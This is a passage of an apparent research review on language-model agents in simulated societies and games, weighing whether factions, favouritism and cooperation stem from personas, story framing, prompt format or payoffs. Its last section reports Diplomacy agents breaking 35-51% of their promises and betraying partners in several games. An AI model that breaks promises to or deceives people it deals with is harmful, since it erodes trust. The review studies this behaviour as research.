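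Arbitrary labels slowed the elections down. Labelled groups of nine took 1.31 times as many rounds as unlabelled ones, and groups of twelve took 1.15 times as many. If the agents had been using the labels strategically to agree on a leader, with a rule such as "vote for the blue candidate", the elections should have been faster. The labelled groups also gave fewer correct answers, with success rates 0.91 and 0.89 times those of the unlabelled groups, so the camps hindered the agents if their goal was to answer correctly.

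### Having a persona and having a particular one

Riedl (2025) found in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* that which personas agents have can matter less than whether they have any. In the main experiment, ten GPT-4.1 agents each picked a number from 0 to 50, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate or see one another's guesses, and after each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

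Identical agents do badly at this game. If the target is 183 and all ten agents guess 18, the total is 180. If they all guess 19, it is 190, so the group swings between too low and too high. To hit the target, some agents have to guess higher than others.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. The first used plain instructions. The second gave each agent a persona, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music, and the third also told the agents to think about what others might guess. Riedl tested whether individual agents kept to their own patterns of guessing. Such differences between agents were more common with personas, and more common still with the added instruction. Some agents drew on their characters' lives, and one cited its experience of "corraling cattle or wrangling numbers".

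Each group drew its ten personas from the same library of 20, so Riedl could check whether particular characters mattered. Riedl found no evidence that they affected a group's success, its speed or two measures of how its members' guesses fitted together. More diverse groups did no better. Riedl concludes that personas give the agents a basis for differentiating themselves, and that the particular characters matter much less.

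The library tested this conclusion only weakly. GPT-4.1 wrote all 20 personas in response to one request for diverse people, and the groups hardly differed in diversity. Their diversity scores, based on ratings on a ten-point scale, had a mean of about 5.5 and a standard deviation of 0.385. A library that included sworn enemies might have given a different result. Factions also could not form in the game, because no agent could choose or favour a partner.

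Differences among agents did not always improve results. GPT-4.1's success rate was about the same in all three conditions. In reruns with 100 groups per condition, personas raised the success rate from 51% to 71% for Qwen3, a gap of about three standard errors, and from 60% to 75% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Riedl also measured whether the current guesses of three agents helped predict the group's later error, a sign that the agents were working towards a shared result. With GPT-4.1, the guesses helped only when agents had both personas and the instruction to think about others. No group received the instruction without personas, so the experiment cannot show whether the personas were necessary.

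These results reveal a problem with deleting personas altogether. If every agent runs on the same model with the same prompt, the agents are near-copies. Factions might then fail to form because the agents have no way to tell potential allies apart, even if the plot in the old personas had not caused the earlier factions. An experimenter can guard against this by replacing the personas with harmless differences, such as hobbies. A visible colour would be a poor choice, since agents can form camps around colours.

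### What an ablation can show

If removing Vera's persona ends her feud with Oskar, the feud depended on the persona. It could have depended on her resentment, her ambition, or only on her having a distinct character. Replacing the persona with a single sentence can help distinguish these possibilities.

| Vera's new persona | What it keeps | What a feud would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| "You want to be mayor." | The goal | She opposes Oskar because he is in her way |
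| "You have spent years in Oskar's shadow." | The resentment | The story is enough without the ambition |
| "You keep bees." | A difference from her neighbours | Neither the ambition nor the resentment is necessary |

If the first two conditions both produce a feud, either cause is sufficient. Even a feud under the first would not prove that the agents were acting strategically, so the experimenter would still need to vary the value of the office.

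The replacement also has to work as intended. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) tested personas in the board game Ludo and found most of them weak and unreliable. The "greedy" persona had the strongest effects, probably because it named a concrete goal, advancing towards home, and not just a style of play. Telling one model, Haiku, to play safely made it capture opponents' pieces more often in situations where it could have chosen safety, up from 66% to 88% of the time. If a "peaceful" persona had never made an agent peaceful, an experimenter who deleted it and saw no change might wrongly conclude that personas don't matter.

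A clean ablation also has to start on the first day. If the experimenter deletes Vera's persona after the feud has begun, her memories of it remain, and persona and memory swaps by Alisch and colleagues indicate that memories alone can change an agent's behaviour.

A faction that persists after the personas are removed is no easier to explain. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), a king and peasants draw on a shared resource, and the king moves last with no limit on what he takes. The researchers suspected the models might be acting out a literary tyrant, so they renamed the king "Agent D" and the peasants "Agent A" but kept the rules and payoffs. Behaviour hardly changed. With GPT-4o-mini, the leader's extraction rate was 98.3% and the resource collapsed within about one round in all five runs. With GPT-4o, the rate was 30.0% and the resource lasted all twelve rounds in all five runs.

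The researchers attribute both results to the structure of the game. The renaming does rule out the word "king" as the cause in these two models. But both models faced the same structure and payoffs, and one ruined the resource while the other preserved it, so something in the models must account for the difference, whether a trained disposition to take or share or a better grasp of what would happen next. A faction that persists after its personas are removed could likewise come from a habit of the model, and would then continue even if the agents stopped benefiting from it.

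## Keeping the game and changing the story

A matched-story design replaces the whole scene, whereas renaming the king "Agent D" changed only a few words. The experimenter writes several versions of one task, keeping the actions, limits and information the same and changing only the setting, roles and names. If agents behave differently across the versions by more than chance would explain, the difference comes from the story.

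Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, give an exact condition for games with payoffs. A retelling is payoff-equivalent if each action in the old version has one counterpart in the new one, and every combination of actions pays the players the same as before:

u′ᵢ(ℓ₁(a₁), ℓ₂(a₂)) = uᵢ(a₁, a₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two players' actions, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ translate those actions into the new story, and uᵢ and u′ᵢ are player i's payoffs in the old and new versions.

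The alliance game in which an agent earns 5 by staying alone against a willing ally could be presented as a story about two old friends sharing a cabin for the winter or about two rival fur traders. Staying alone is the best response in both stories, so a strategic agent should do so each time. An agent continuing a story should ally with the friend but not with the rival. The game in which that payoff is 3 would make a poor test because it has two equilibria.

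Identical behaviour across stories doesn't prove strategy either, since an agent that always picks the first option on the menu would also behave identically.

### Executives and friends

*Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023), an early experiment of this kind, combined four two-player games with five stories: a summit between heads of state, a meeting of two chief executives, a negotiation over environmental commitments, a talk between colleagues competing for a promotion, and a chat between friends seeking a compromise. Three models played each combination 300 times. GPT-3.5 responded mainly to the story. GPT-4 responded mainly to the game, except in the chat between friends, and Llama 2 responded to both.

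Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues later read approximate cooperation rates off the published charts for two of the stories.

| Game | GPT-4, executives | GPT-4, friends | Llama 2, executives | Llama 2, friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (betrayal always pays more) | 0% | 98.7% | 3.3% | 91.3% |
| Snowdrift (it pays to do the opposite of the other player) | 0% | 99.0% | 14.0% | 93.0% |
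| Stag hunt (it pays to do the same as the other player) | 81.7% | 99.7% | 56.7% | 100% |
| Harmony (cooperation always pays more) | 100% | 100% | 86.0% | 100% |

As an executive, GPT-4 adjusted to the payoffs, though crudely. The journal version, *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (2024), reports that GPT-4 betrayed when betraying a cooperator earned the top payoff of 10, and cooperated when mutual cooperation earned it. As a friend, it cooperated in every game, regardless of the payoffs.

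GPT-4's explanations suggest another reading of this result, which otherwise looks like strong evidence for role-play. When the story involved friends, GPT-4 stressed the value of a long relationship, although the rules described no such relationship. If that reasoning drove its choices, GPT-4 was weighing payoffs that the story had led it to imagine. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* makes the general point that rewording a game can change how an agent interprets it, even when the numbers stay the same. People respond to labels too. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite a classic experiment in which players cooperated at different rates in the same prisoner's dilemma depending on whether its name suggested a community or a market.

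Later studies have found that the effect can depend on the two words used to name the actions. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its larger models cooperated at or near 100% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma whenever the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", regardless of the framing or payoff values. When the researchers renamed the actions "Circle" and "Square", all four models switched to mixing the two erratically. The smallest model, with eight billion parameters, seemed self-interested because it recognised the game. It cooperated 2% of the time when the game was named and 100% of the time when the same payoffs appeared as a neutral task.

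A bare payoff table is not a neutral baseline either, since it may suggest a textbook exercise. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), adding numerical payoffs to realistic scenarios made models act more in their own interest, and most models chose the Nash equilibrium when given 490 prisoner's dilemmas as payoffs alone. The benchmark also includes a coordination game in which two players must pick the same option without communicating. Shuffling the options lowered the success rate by an average of 10.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 85%, so some of the apparent coordination came from the options' positions.

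A more robust result comes from *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025). Models did well in repeated games that reward self-interest and worse in games that require coordination, and this pattern survived the paper's robustness checks.

### Three investigations with one set of rules

The most thorough matched-story experiment uses tasks without a payoff table. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, built three text games. In the first, a student investigates a disease outbreak on a tropical island; in the second, a support engineer traces a computer fault; and in the third, a detective looks for a stolen diamond in a Victorian mansion.

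Each game has four stages, in which the agent must name the type of problem, identify the specific culprit, trace the source and choose or reconstruct the method. The agent can read a document, talk to a character, run a test or move between six locations. It can use each source once per stage, and the software clears the agent's memory between stages except for the last answer. Wang and colleagues ran three models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B) with ten personas on seven scenarios per game, three times each, totalling 1,890 sessions. The personas described learning styles, such as "methodical" or "hands-on", and their wording was the same in every game.

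The table shows how GPT-4o divided its actions. Moves between locations make up the rest.

| Story | Read | Talk | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 24% | 29% | 6% |
| Computer fault | 58% | 6% | 7% |
| Stolen diamond | 39% | 18% | 19% |

In all three models, agents talked most in the disease story, read most in the computer story and tested most in the detective story. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training text, in which doctors consult patients, engineers read documentation and detectives gather forensic evidence. They call these tendencies narrative priors.

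Wang and colleagues compared story with persona by calculating how much of the variation in behaviour each accounted for. For reading, talking and testing, the story accounted for 5 to 31 times as much as the persona. The one exception among the four actions was movement in Llama, where the persona accounted for slightly more (25% against 21%). A statistical classifier could identify the story from an agent's behaviour at least 99.7% of the time, but it could identify the persona only 25 to 41% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. When they trained the classifier on one story and tested it on another, its accuracy at identifying the persona fell to 10.4%.

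The ratio of 5 to 31 depends on which stories and personas the researchers chose. A disease outbreak is very different from a computer fault, but a "quick and intuitive" persona is similar to a "confident and decisive" one. Personas could still matter a great deal within one story. In the disease game with Llama, success rates ranged from 0% to 100% across personas.

The games are also not perfectly matched. The computer story has five characters and the others have seven, and the detective story has 15 documents instead of 12. These differences are too small to explain the results. The disease and detective stories have the same number of characters, yet GPT-4o talked far more in the disease story. It also read less in the detective story than in the computer story, even though the detective story has more documents.

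### Whether the favoured action helped

Agents might read more in the computer story because documents are more useful there. Wang and colleagues checked whether agents that used a story's favoured action more often also succeeded more often. In the computer story they did, in all three models, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.35. In the six combinations of model and story from the other two stories, agents that used the favoured action more often succeeded less often in three, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.29, and more often in one. The remaining two showed no clear relationship.

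Wang and colleagues conclude that narrative priors are not strategic adaptations. The correlations only partly support this, because agents that were already stuck may have kept talking when they couldn't find a better action. The correlations also suggest that, although the games offered the same actions, the same action was worth more in some stories than in others.

The tendencies persisted in two further tests with GPT-4o. In the first, Wang and colleagues replaced the action verbs with codes such as "ACTION_BETA". None of the three tendencies weakened, and the share of talking in the disease story rose from 31% to 52%. Renaming the moves "Circle" and "Square" had the opposite result in the prisoner's dilemma, so a story's influence seems to come from the names of the moves in that game but from the setting in the investigations. In the second test, the researchers instructed agents in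 the prompt to devote at least 60% of their actions to one type. Agents usually took more actions of that type, but how far they complied still depended on the story.

### Words that carry a persona from one story to another

Some personas did leave a recognisable trace in every story. Wang and colleagues measured this with a consistency index. They described each persona's behaviour in a story by its differences from that story's average, and then averaged the correlations between the three pairs of stories. For the sociable persona on GPT-4o,

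consistency = (−0.23 + 0.13 + 0.76) / 3 = 0.22

This persona "strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion", wording that points directly to the action of talking. The researchers rewrote it without such wording, as someone who values "collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making", and the index fell 95%, to 0.01.

The percentage makes the result look bigger than it is, because the index was low to begin with and most of the fall came from one pair of stories, the computer fault and the diamond, where the correlation went from 0.76 to 0.22. The new wording is also much more obscure, so the fall may reflect the jargon as well as the missing action words. For a second persona, which tries to cover every source, Wang and colleagues report a fall from 0.86 to 0.37. But elsewhere in the paper the same persona starts at about zero on the same model, which makes this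 replication hard to interpret.

If the finding holds, people who write personas for simulated societies can expect "Vera votes against Oskar's proposals" to produce similar behaviour in a village and on a spaceship, but "Vera has a competitive spirit" might mean something different in each.

### From investigations to alliances

Wang and colleagues' agents worked alone. The characters they talked to were part of the game, so the agents could not favour one another or form factions. Applying the result to alliances therefore requires several assumptions.

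The most basic assumption is that stories influence agents' choice of partners, as they influence the choice between reading and talking. This is plausible, since the training text associates royal courts with plots at least as firmly as it associates engineers with manuals. But a story that only makes all agents more hostile to one another produces general conflict. To produce factions, it also has to suggest who belongs with whom.

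A second assumption is that the tendency persists when agents interact with each other. Agents in the investigations read documents, which don't react to them as a snubbed neighbour would. The neighbour's reaction could turn a small initial bias into a feud, or correct the bias if the reaction is kind. Agents in the investigations were also never told what each action was worth. An agent that knows an alliance will double its food may pay less attention to the setting than one with only the setting to guide it.

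### The same persona as a paragraph, a list or a table

Any test of stories has to rule out the possibility that the model is reacting to the form of the text rather than to the story. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Ju, Williams and colleagues, 2024) found that minor rewording or even extra spaces could change simulations of how opinions spread. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) showed that such effects can be large in a game.

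Ye and colleagues had two copies of a model play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the same persona, a strategist who wants to maximise its long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit and stays competitive. They wrote the persona as a paragraph, as a bulleted list and as a table, and ran 30 games with each. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bulleted list than with the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

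*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, a fuller October 2026 study by the same team, reports cooperation rates for GPT-5.2 of 98.2% with the paragraph and 23.0% with the bullets. The table shows how much cooperation in that study changed from the paragraph version, in percentage points.

| Model | Bulleted list | Table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
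| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

Neither main account predicts this. An agent playing a character should behave the same way in all three formats because the character is the same, and a strategic agent should too because the payoffs are the same. The role-play account can't easily explain the difference by pointing out that the list puts "stay strategic and competitive" on its own line, which makes the character sound fiercer. The table does the same, and GPT-5.2 cooperated almost as much with the table as with the paragraph.

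Sensitivity to format can therefore cause errors larger than the effects under study. If a researcher wrote the friends' story as a paragraph and the traders' story as a list, GPT-5.2 might cooperate 75 points more among friends without responding to friendship. Using the same format for both stories removes that error, but a story might still have an effect only when it appears as a list. A sound comparison requires testing each story in several formats and on several models.

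The team also changed the description of the game. One version came closer to changing the story by calling the moves "cooperate fairly" and "exploit". GPT-5.2 cooperated 19.3 points more often with this wording than with the standard one, a much smaller effect than that of the bullets. In the other three models the change was small or too uncertain to count. The moral version also left out the name "Prisoner's Dilemma", so part of the effect may come from the model no longer recognising the game. Cooperation under the standard wording must have been at most about 81% to rise by 19.3 points, yet the same paragraph persona had reached 98.2% in the format experiment. Some other difference between the two experiments may therefore have mattered nearly as much as the moral language.

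Changing the format of the record of past rounds (table or sentences, with or without summary statistics) had less effect. The largest clear change was 6.2 points, again in GPT-5.2.

### Opponents and other agents

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* also compares games between two language-model agents with games against simple programs. Switching from the paragraph to the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four programs and by 75 points against a copy of itself. The study concludes that interaction can amplify the effect of a small difference in the prompt, though with DeepSeek it reduced the effect. Amplification makes sense in a repeated game, where one betrayal provokes another, and it could turn a slight bias into lasting factions.

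The prompts may be part of the explanation, however. Against a program that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 more points a round with the table persona than with the paragraph, according to Ye and colleagues. Constant betrayal earns 5 points a round there and constant cooperation earns 3, so the agent with the table must have betrayed the program almost every time. Yet two agents with that same table cooperated with each other about 97% of the time. Before the first move, an agent has no history to show which kind of partner it faces, so the prompts themselves probably differed. In the study's templates for past rounds, the other player is "Opponent" in games against programs and "Other agent" in games between models, and those words alone could suggest different stories.

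### Whom agents reply to

The same team's simulated social network comes closer to modelling factions, because its agents choose whom to engage with. It has 100 agents, each with a short biography and a fixed opinion on whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strictly. Over 15 rounds, active agents see recent posts from their neighbours and can post, repost, reply or do nothing. The researchers measure how many reposts and replies are between agents in the same opinion camp.

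Ye and colleagues first varied the network. When agents started with few like-minded neighbours, 46.2% of interactions stayed within a camp. With somewhat more, the share rose to about 54%. The October study then kept the network fixed and wrote each persona either as a list or as prose. GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action in 99.7% of matched decisions, but the same target in only 55.1%. Some of that disagreement would occur by chance in any two runs, since feeds diverge as soon as one post differs. But there was also a systematic shift, with GPT-5.2 agents engaging with the other camps 5.2 points more often when their personas were in prose. Gemini agents did so 2.3 points more often, and DeepSeek agents 7.4 points less often.

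The two personas differed in more than layout, because the list gave the agent's opinion as a number from −2 to 2 with a key, and the prose gave it in words. Engagement also counts hostile replies the same as friendly ones, so the experiment shows that format can change whom agents interact with, but not that it changes whom they side with.

Ye and colleagues distinguish conditions of the social process from details of the software. If echo chambers appear only where like-minded agents begin as neighbours, the researcher should limit the claim to such networks. But a researcher who finds them only when personas are written as bullet points has learned little about society. For the question of why factions form, the story is part of the social process, while the format is a software detail.

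Even the findings about sensitivity need to be replicated. In the May paper, showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts instead of five strengthened the separation between camps, while making agents active more often had no clear effect. In the October study, which used the same model and settings, making agents active more often strengthened the separation, while showing them more posts had no clear effect.

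### Retelling a choice between groups

Few studies have kept the game the same and changed the story to examine alliances. In April 2026, Guo and colleagues wrote that research on language models in games had focused on two-player games and neglected how larger numbers of agents form coalitions.

An experiment in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) comes fairly close. Agents in a public goods game chose between a group whose members could sanction one another and a group without sanctions. The researchers then retold the game as a community project in which "community members" made "investments" and joined an "Accountable" or an "Independent" group. The main results did not change significantly. In one comparison, average contributions were 18.71 tokens out of 20 with the original wording and 18.79 with the new wording.

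The researchers take this as a sign that strategic calculation matters more than phrasing. The evidence is weak because they ran the new version only once, and agents with a trained habit of contributing would also have behaved alike in both versions. A community project is also a friendly setting, so a version about rival gangs, with the same rules and payoffs, would have been more likely to reveal any effect of the story.

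The earlier food table for Vera, Oskar and Petra would suit a fuller test. One version could keep the winter village, a second could describe three couriers sharing delivery routes, and a third could be set at a court full of plots. The same two positions would earn the most together in every version, but the experimenter would rotate the characters through all three positions so that no name or role always belonged to the best-paid pair. The experimenter would also write each version in several formats. To limit imagined payoffs, the prompt would state that the groups last one day and affect nothing afterwards. GPT-4 invented a future with its friend despite the rules, so the experimenter should also ask separate copies of the agents what they expect to gain, which would keep the question from influencing the choices.

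## Changing what alliances pay

A payoff perturbation changes what agents earn from an alliance but keeps the village, names and personas the same. Few researchers have changed alliance payoffs directly. More often, they have made favouring an ally reduce an agent's own payoff, or multiplied every payoff by the same number. Only a handful of experiments reverse which choice is best.

### Putting a price on loyalty

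In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents still favour their own group when doing so leaves them worse off. Chen ran about 4,400 small societies on fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. In the core version, eight agents with handles such as A7 belonged to two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, which the software reshuffled for every society. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other group. The software logged every gift, with the group names, for the agents involved.

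Each agent then made a series of one-off decisions in separate calls, so that no decision could influence the next. In the free version of the task, the agent had to give away all ten points and received nothing either way. In the costly version it could keep as many as it liked, so every point it gave was a point it lost. Favouritism is the number of points for the candidate from the agent's own group minus the number for the candidate from the other group. Two comparisons separate the possible causes:

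label effect = favouritism with labels but no history − favouritism with neither

history effect = favouritism with labels and history − favouritism with labels but no history

| Model | Label effect, free | Label effect, costly | History effect, free | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
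| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

When giving was free, the group name alone led GPT-5.6 Terra to send nearly everything to its own side, so history could add almost nothing. When giving meant a loss for the giver, the name had much less effect and history had much more. The name's effect was about 2 to 7 points smaller in this second task for all twelve OpenAI models where it exceeded 3 points in the free one.

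Chen also changed the free prompt one phrase at a time on GPT-4.1-mini. Under the original wording, more than half of the agents' splits gave everything to one candidate. Deleting the sentence "you receive nothing either way" cut this share to 25%, and letting agents keep points cut it to zero. Chen concludes that a free choice encourages a model to act out its group membership. This is good evidence for role-play, but only where agents give up nothing by being loyal, as in every earlier study of this kind that Chen could find. The colour labels in Soffer and colleagues' tests also swayed answers that earned no reward.

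Part of the history effect arises because agents with a history generally give away more points. Without a history, agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, depending on the model. With a history, they kept between 0 and 2.8 on every model except GPT-6 Astra and GPT-4.1-nano. Suppose an agent always sends three quarters of its gifts to its own group. If it gives 4 points without a history, it splits them 3 and 1, a favouritism of 2. If it gives all 10 with a history, it splits them 7.5 and 2.5, a favouritism of 5. The history effect would be 3 points, although the agent's preference for its group had not changed.

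The same figures are a problem for the strategic account. In a one-off decision, an agent that maximises its points should keep all ten, yet agents with a history gave away at least seven. They may have expected their partners to return the favour, much as GPT-4 invented a future with its friend, but there was no later round in which partners could do so. When loyalty meant giving up points, most of the favouritism based on a name alone disappeared, but the agents still did not maximise their payoffs.

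GPT-6 Astra split its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 did so almost every time. Making loyalty less rewarding reveals nothing about such models, because they show no favouritism that could decrease.

The size of the effects also depends on the wording. When Chen rewrote the costly task in plain prose, GPT-4.1-mini's history effect fell from 3.77 points to −0.10. The effect stayed above 2 points on nine stronger models under all four wordings, so the evidence for a history effect comes from those nine models.

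### What agents had seen their group do

To find out which aspect of a shared history matters, Chen replaced the ten real rounds with scripted ones. The next table shows favouritism in the costly task after four of the scripts. In the last script, each group generally favoured its own members, but the candidate from the agent's own group had been stingy to the agent and the candidate from the other group had been generous.

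| Model | Each group favoured itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured outsiders | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

The points on offer were the same in every column. On all eighteen models, agents favoured whichever side they had seen their own group favour, whether that was the group itself or outsiders, as norm conformity predicts. Their favouring of outsiders also counts against the explanation that they were recalling published experiments, since an agent reciting the theory of arbitrary groups would not do this.

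The agents may instead have been repaying whoever had been generous to them. If an agent's group favours outsiders, its members have probably given the agent little. But repayment does not fully explain the favouritism. In a further script, agents saw only their own past gifts, so they had no record of anyone's generosity to repay. Most models still favoured their own group by about 5 points, because they were continuing their own earlier behaviour.

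Personal experience did count for more with more capable models. When an insider had been stingy and an outsider generous, the eleven stronger OpenAI models favoured the outsider, while the four smallest favoured the insider. A strategist would pick the partner with the better record if the relationship were going to continue. In a one-off decision that choice brings no benefit, so it looks more like a habit of reciprocity.

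The scripts also explain GPT-6 Astra's even splits. Astra opened every real society by splitting evenly, saw other copies of itself do the same, and carried on. When a script showed two groups that favoured themselves, Astra took sides as the other models did. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, copied generosity towards outsiders but hardly copied favouritism towards its own group. A trained reluctance to favour its own group would explain this.

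Agents also favour strangers who share their group's label. GPT-4.1-mini favoured newcomers with its own group's label by about 3.5 points more after a real history than without one. When Chen hid the labels and gave familiar candidates new handles, favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. A faction in a simulated town could therefore recruit agents its members have never met, if something marks them as members.

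### Betrayal, repair and scandal

In another experiment, ten real rounds were followed by five scripted ones, in which two named members of the agent's own group targeted it and the rest of the group went along. Agents rated how strongly they identified with each group from 1 to 7, and the gap between the two ratings shifted against their own group by 3 to 9 points on every OpenAI model. On twelve of the fifteen models, agents also gave less to members who had taken no part in the targeting. They mostly kept those points instead of giving them to the other group.

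After the betrayal, one of four things happened: nothing, an apology from the culprits, the return of the points they had taken, or a public reprimand from the rest of the group. Every response helped, and the reprimand worked best on 14 of the 15 models. With GPT-5.6 Terra, favouritism towards the agent's own group fifteen rounds later was

- 2.3 with no response
- 6.1 after an apology
- 6.9 after the return of the points
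- 9.3 after a reprimand.

Returning the points was the only response that changed what the victim had, and across models it helped about as much as an apology. Chen interprets the reprimand's advantage as a sign of conformity, because a reprimand shows what the group approves of. But a strategic agent would also value a reprimand, because it makes another attack less likely. A script in which the group reprimands the culprits but the attacks continue would distinguish the two explanations.

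Agents also paid to escape. Chen added a neutral third group and let agents change groups for 3 of their 10 points. On 13 models, no agents paid in peaceful conditions. After betrayal by their own group, 92 to 100% paid on 14 of 15 models. When the attacks came from another group, every GPT-4.1 agent paid to leave, although none had said it wanted to. Most of the agents that left their group joined the neutral one. Paying 3 points to avoid repeated losses makes strategic sense, and this is some of the study's best evidence that agents weigh costs. However, victims often flee in stories too, so role-play could also explain the result, and Chen did not vary the price of leaving.

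Some agents displayed loyalty even when doing so lost them a point and made no strategic sense. When a script showed a fellow member cheating, almost all agents on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models gave up a point to disavow the cheater in public, which gained them nothing. All Claude Haiku 4.5 agents did the same, but only 12% of Sonnet 5.5 agents and no Opus 5.5 agents did. The share of GPT-6 Astra agents that gave up a point to display the group's badge rose from 0 to 79% after a member succeeded.

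Agents did not hold one member's cheating against the rest of the group. In 14 of 15 models, their gifts to uninvolved members changed by less than a point. Chen had expected agents to be kinder to the whole group after a winner shared a prize, but they were not. Agents changed how they treated everyone with the label after ten rounds of behaviour, but a single act changed only how they treated one member.

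### Offers from a richer group

The experiment closest to changing what agents gain from an alliance used three groups of four agents with public wealth of about 100, 50 and 5 points each. After ten rounds, every agent could change groups for free and take its wealth along. With eight of the fifteen OpenAI models, no agents moved, and with six more, at most 10% did. The poorest agents hardly ever moved, and usually said they stayed because their group had returned their support.

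An invitation from the richest other group changed this for agents on the weaker models. All GPT-4o-mini agents and 93% of GPT-4o agents accepted, as did about half of those on GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.1. On six models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra, only 0 to 3% of agents accepted, and agents on the Claude models accepted just as rarely. The invitation offered no more points than the free move. Agents that accepted it resemble Isabella in Smallville, who rarely turned down a suggestion.

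Chen's conclusion that a formed group "is not for sale" may be too strong, because joining the rich probably didn't earn a poor agent more points. A newcomer received no share of the group's wealth, only whatever its new companions chose to give. On the strong models, agents gave an established member about 9 points and a newcomer about 1. Rich agents were also less generous to their own side than poor agents were. With GPT-4.1, favouritism was 1.2 in the rich group and 5.5 in the poor one. Over the ten rounds, the poor group gained more points than the rich group on 11 of 15 models. Poor agents' refusals to switch therefore fit the strategic account at least as well as they fit loyalty.

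A better test would pay every member of the richer group a fixed income each round and state this in the offer. An agent that moved to that group would then earn more regardless of what its new companions did.

### Multiplying every payoff

The simplest way to raise the stakes of a game is to make all its payoffs larger. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, first posted in January 2026, tested this in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma that the prompt presented as a police interrogation. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both betrayed. A player who betrayed a cooperating partner received 0, and the partner received 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000 and wrote the prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. The main analysis covers 10,000 games played by five models, each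 against itself.

None of this changes the best response in a single round, which is to betray. Depending on what the partner does, betrayal saves a player 2 or 4 points at the original scale and 2,000 or 4,000 at the largest.

Cooperation changed with scale in all five models. The gap between the highest and lowest cooperation rates was 8 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10 for Qwen3 235B, 19 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 24 for GPT-5.4 Nano and 64 for Grok 4.20, whose rates ranged from 27% to 91%. Some models became more cooperative as the numbers grew and others became less so, so averaging across models hid much of the change. The size of the effect also varied with the prompt language, but the Arabic and Chinese prompts are hard to compare with the rest because they listed penalties while telling agents to maximise a reward.

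The scale also changed how personas affected cooperation. When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more often as "selfish" agents than as "cooperative" ones. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more often as "cooperative" agents, while Qwen and Grok still cooperated more often as "selfish" ones.

Most of the change occurred at or below the original scale. Fractional penalties are rare in ordinary text, and the software that divides text into tokens handles them differently, so the models may have been reacting to the form of the numbers. The researchers could not separate this from other causes, such as the prison story remaining equally serious when the sentence shrinks to a fraction. In Chen's study, favouritism per ten points on GPT-4.1-mini stayed the same whether agents divided 4 coins or 100. Those were whole numbers, so the two results are compatible.

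Scaling is therefore more useful as a control than as a test of strategy. Changing the payoffs relative to one another is more informative, because theory then predicts which way behaviour should shift. *FAIRGAME* (2025) compared harsh, conventional and mild versions of the prisoner's dilemma. On average, all the models were more selfish in the harsh version and more cooperative in the mild one, as the theory of repeated games predicts. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) similarly found that agents contributed more to a shared pot when the software multiplied it by a larger factor. The agents in these experiments noticed when cooperation became more or less rewarding, but neither result shows that they would leave a partnership when another became the best available.

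### Promises and alliances in competitive games

Negotiation and elimination games involve real alliances, in which agents choose partners and have reasons to betray them. Most recent studies of these games measure how often agents stay loyal to their allies but do not vary how much agents benefit from loyalty.

In Diplomacy, a board game about European powers, players negotiate freely and then write their moves in secret. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) reports preliminary results in which agents broke between 35% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51% (Kimi K2) of their promises. As models became dominant, they increasingly treated all other players as enemies. This could be strategy, since a leading power needs allies less, but the models could also be imitating conquerors in histories and novels, who turn on their allies too.

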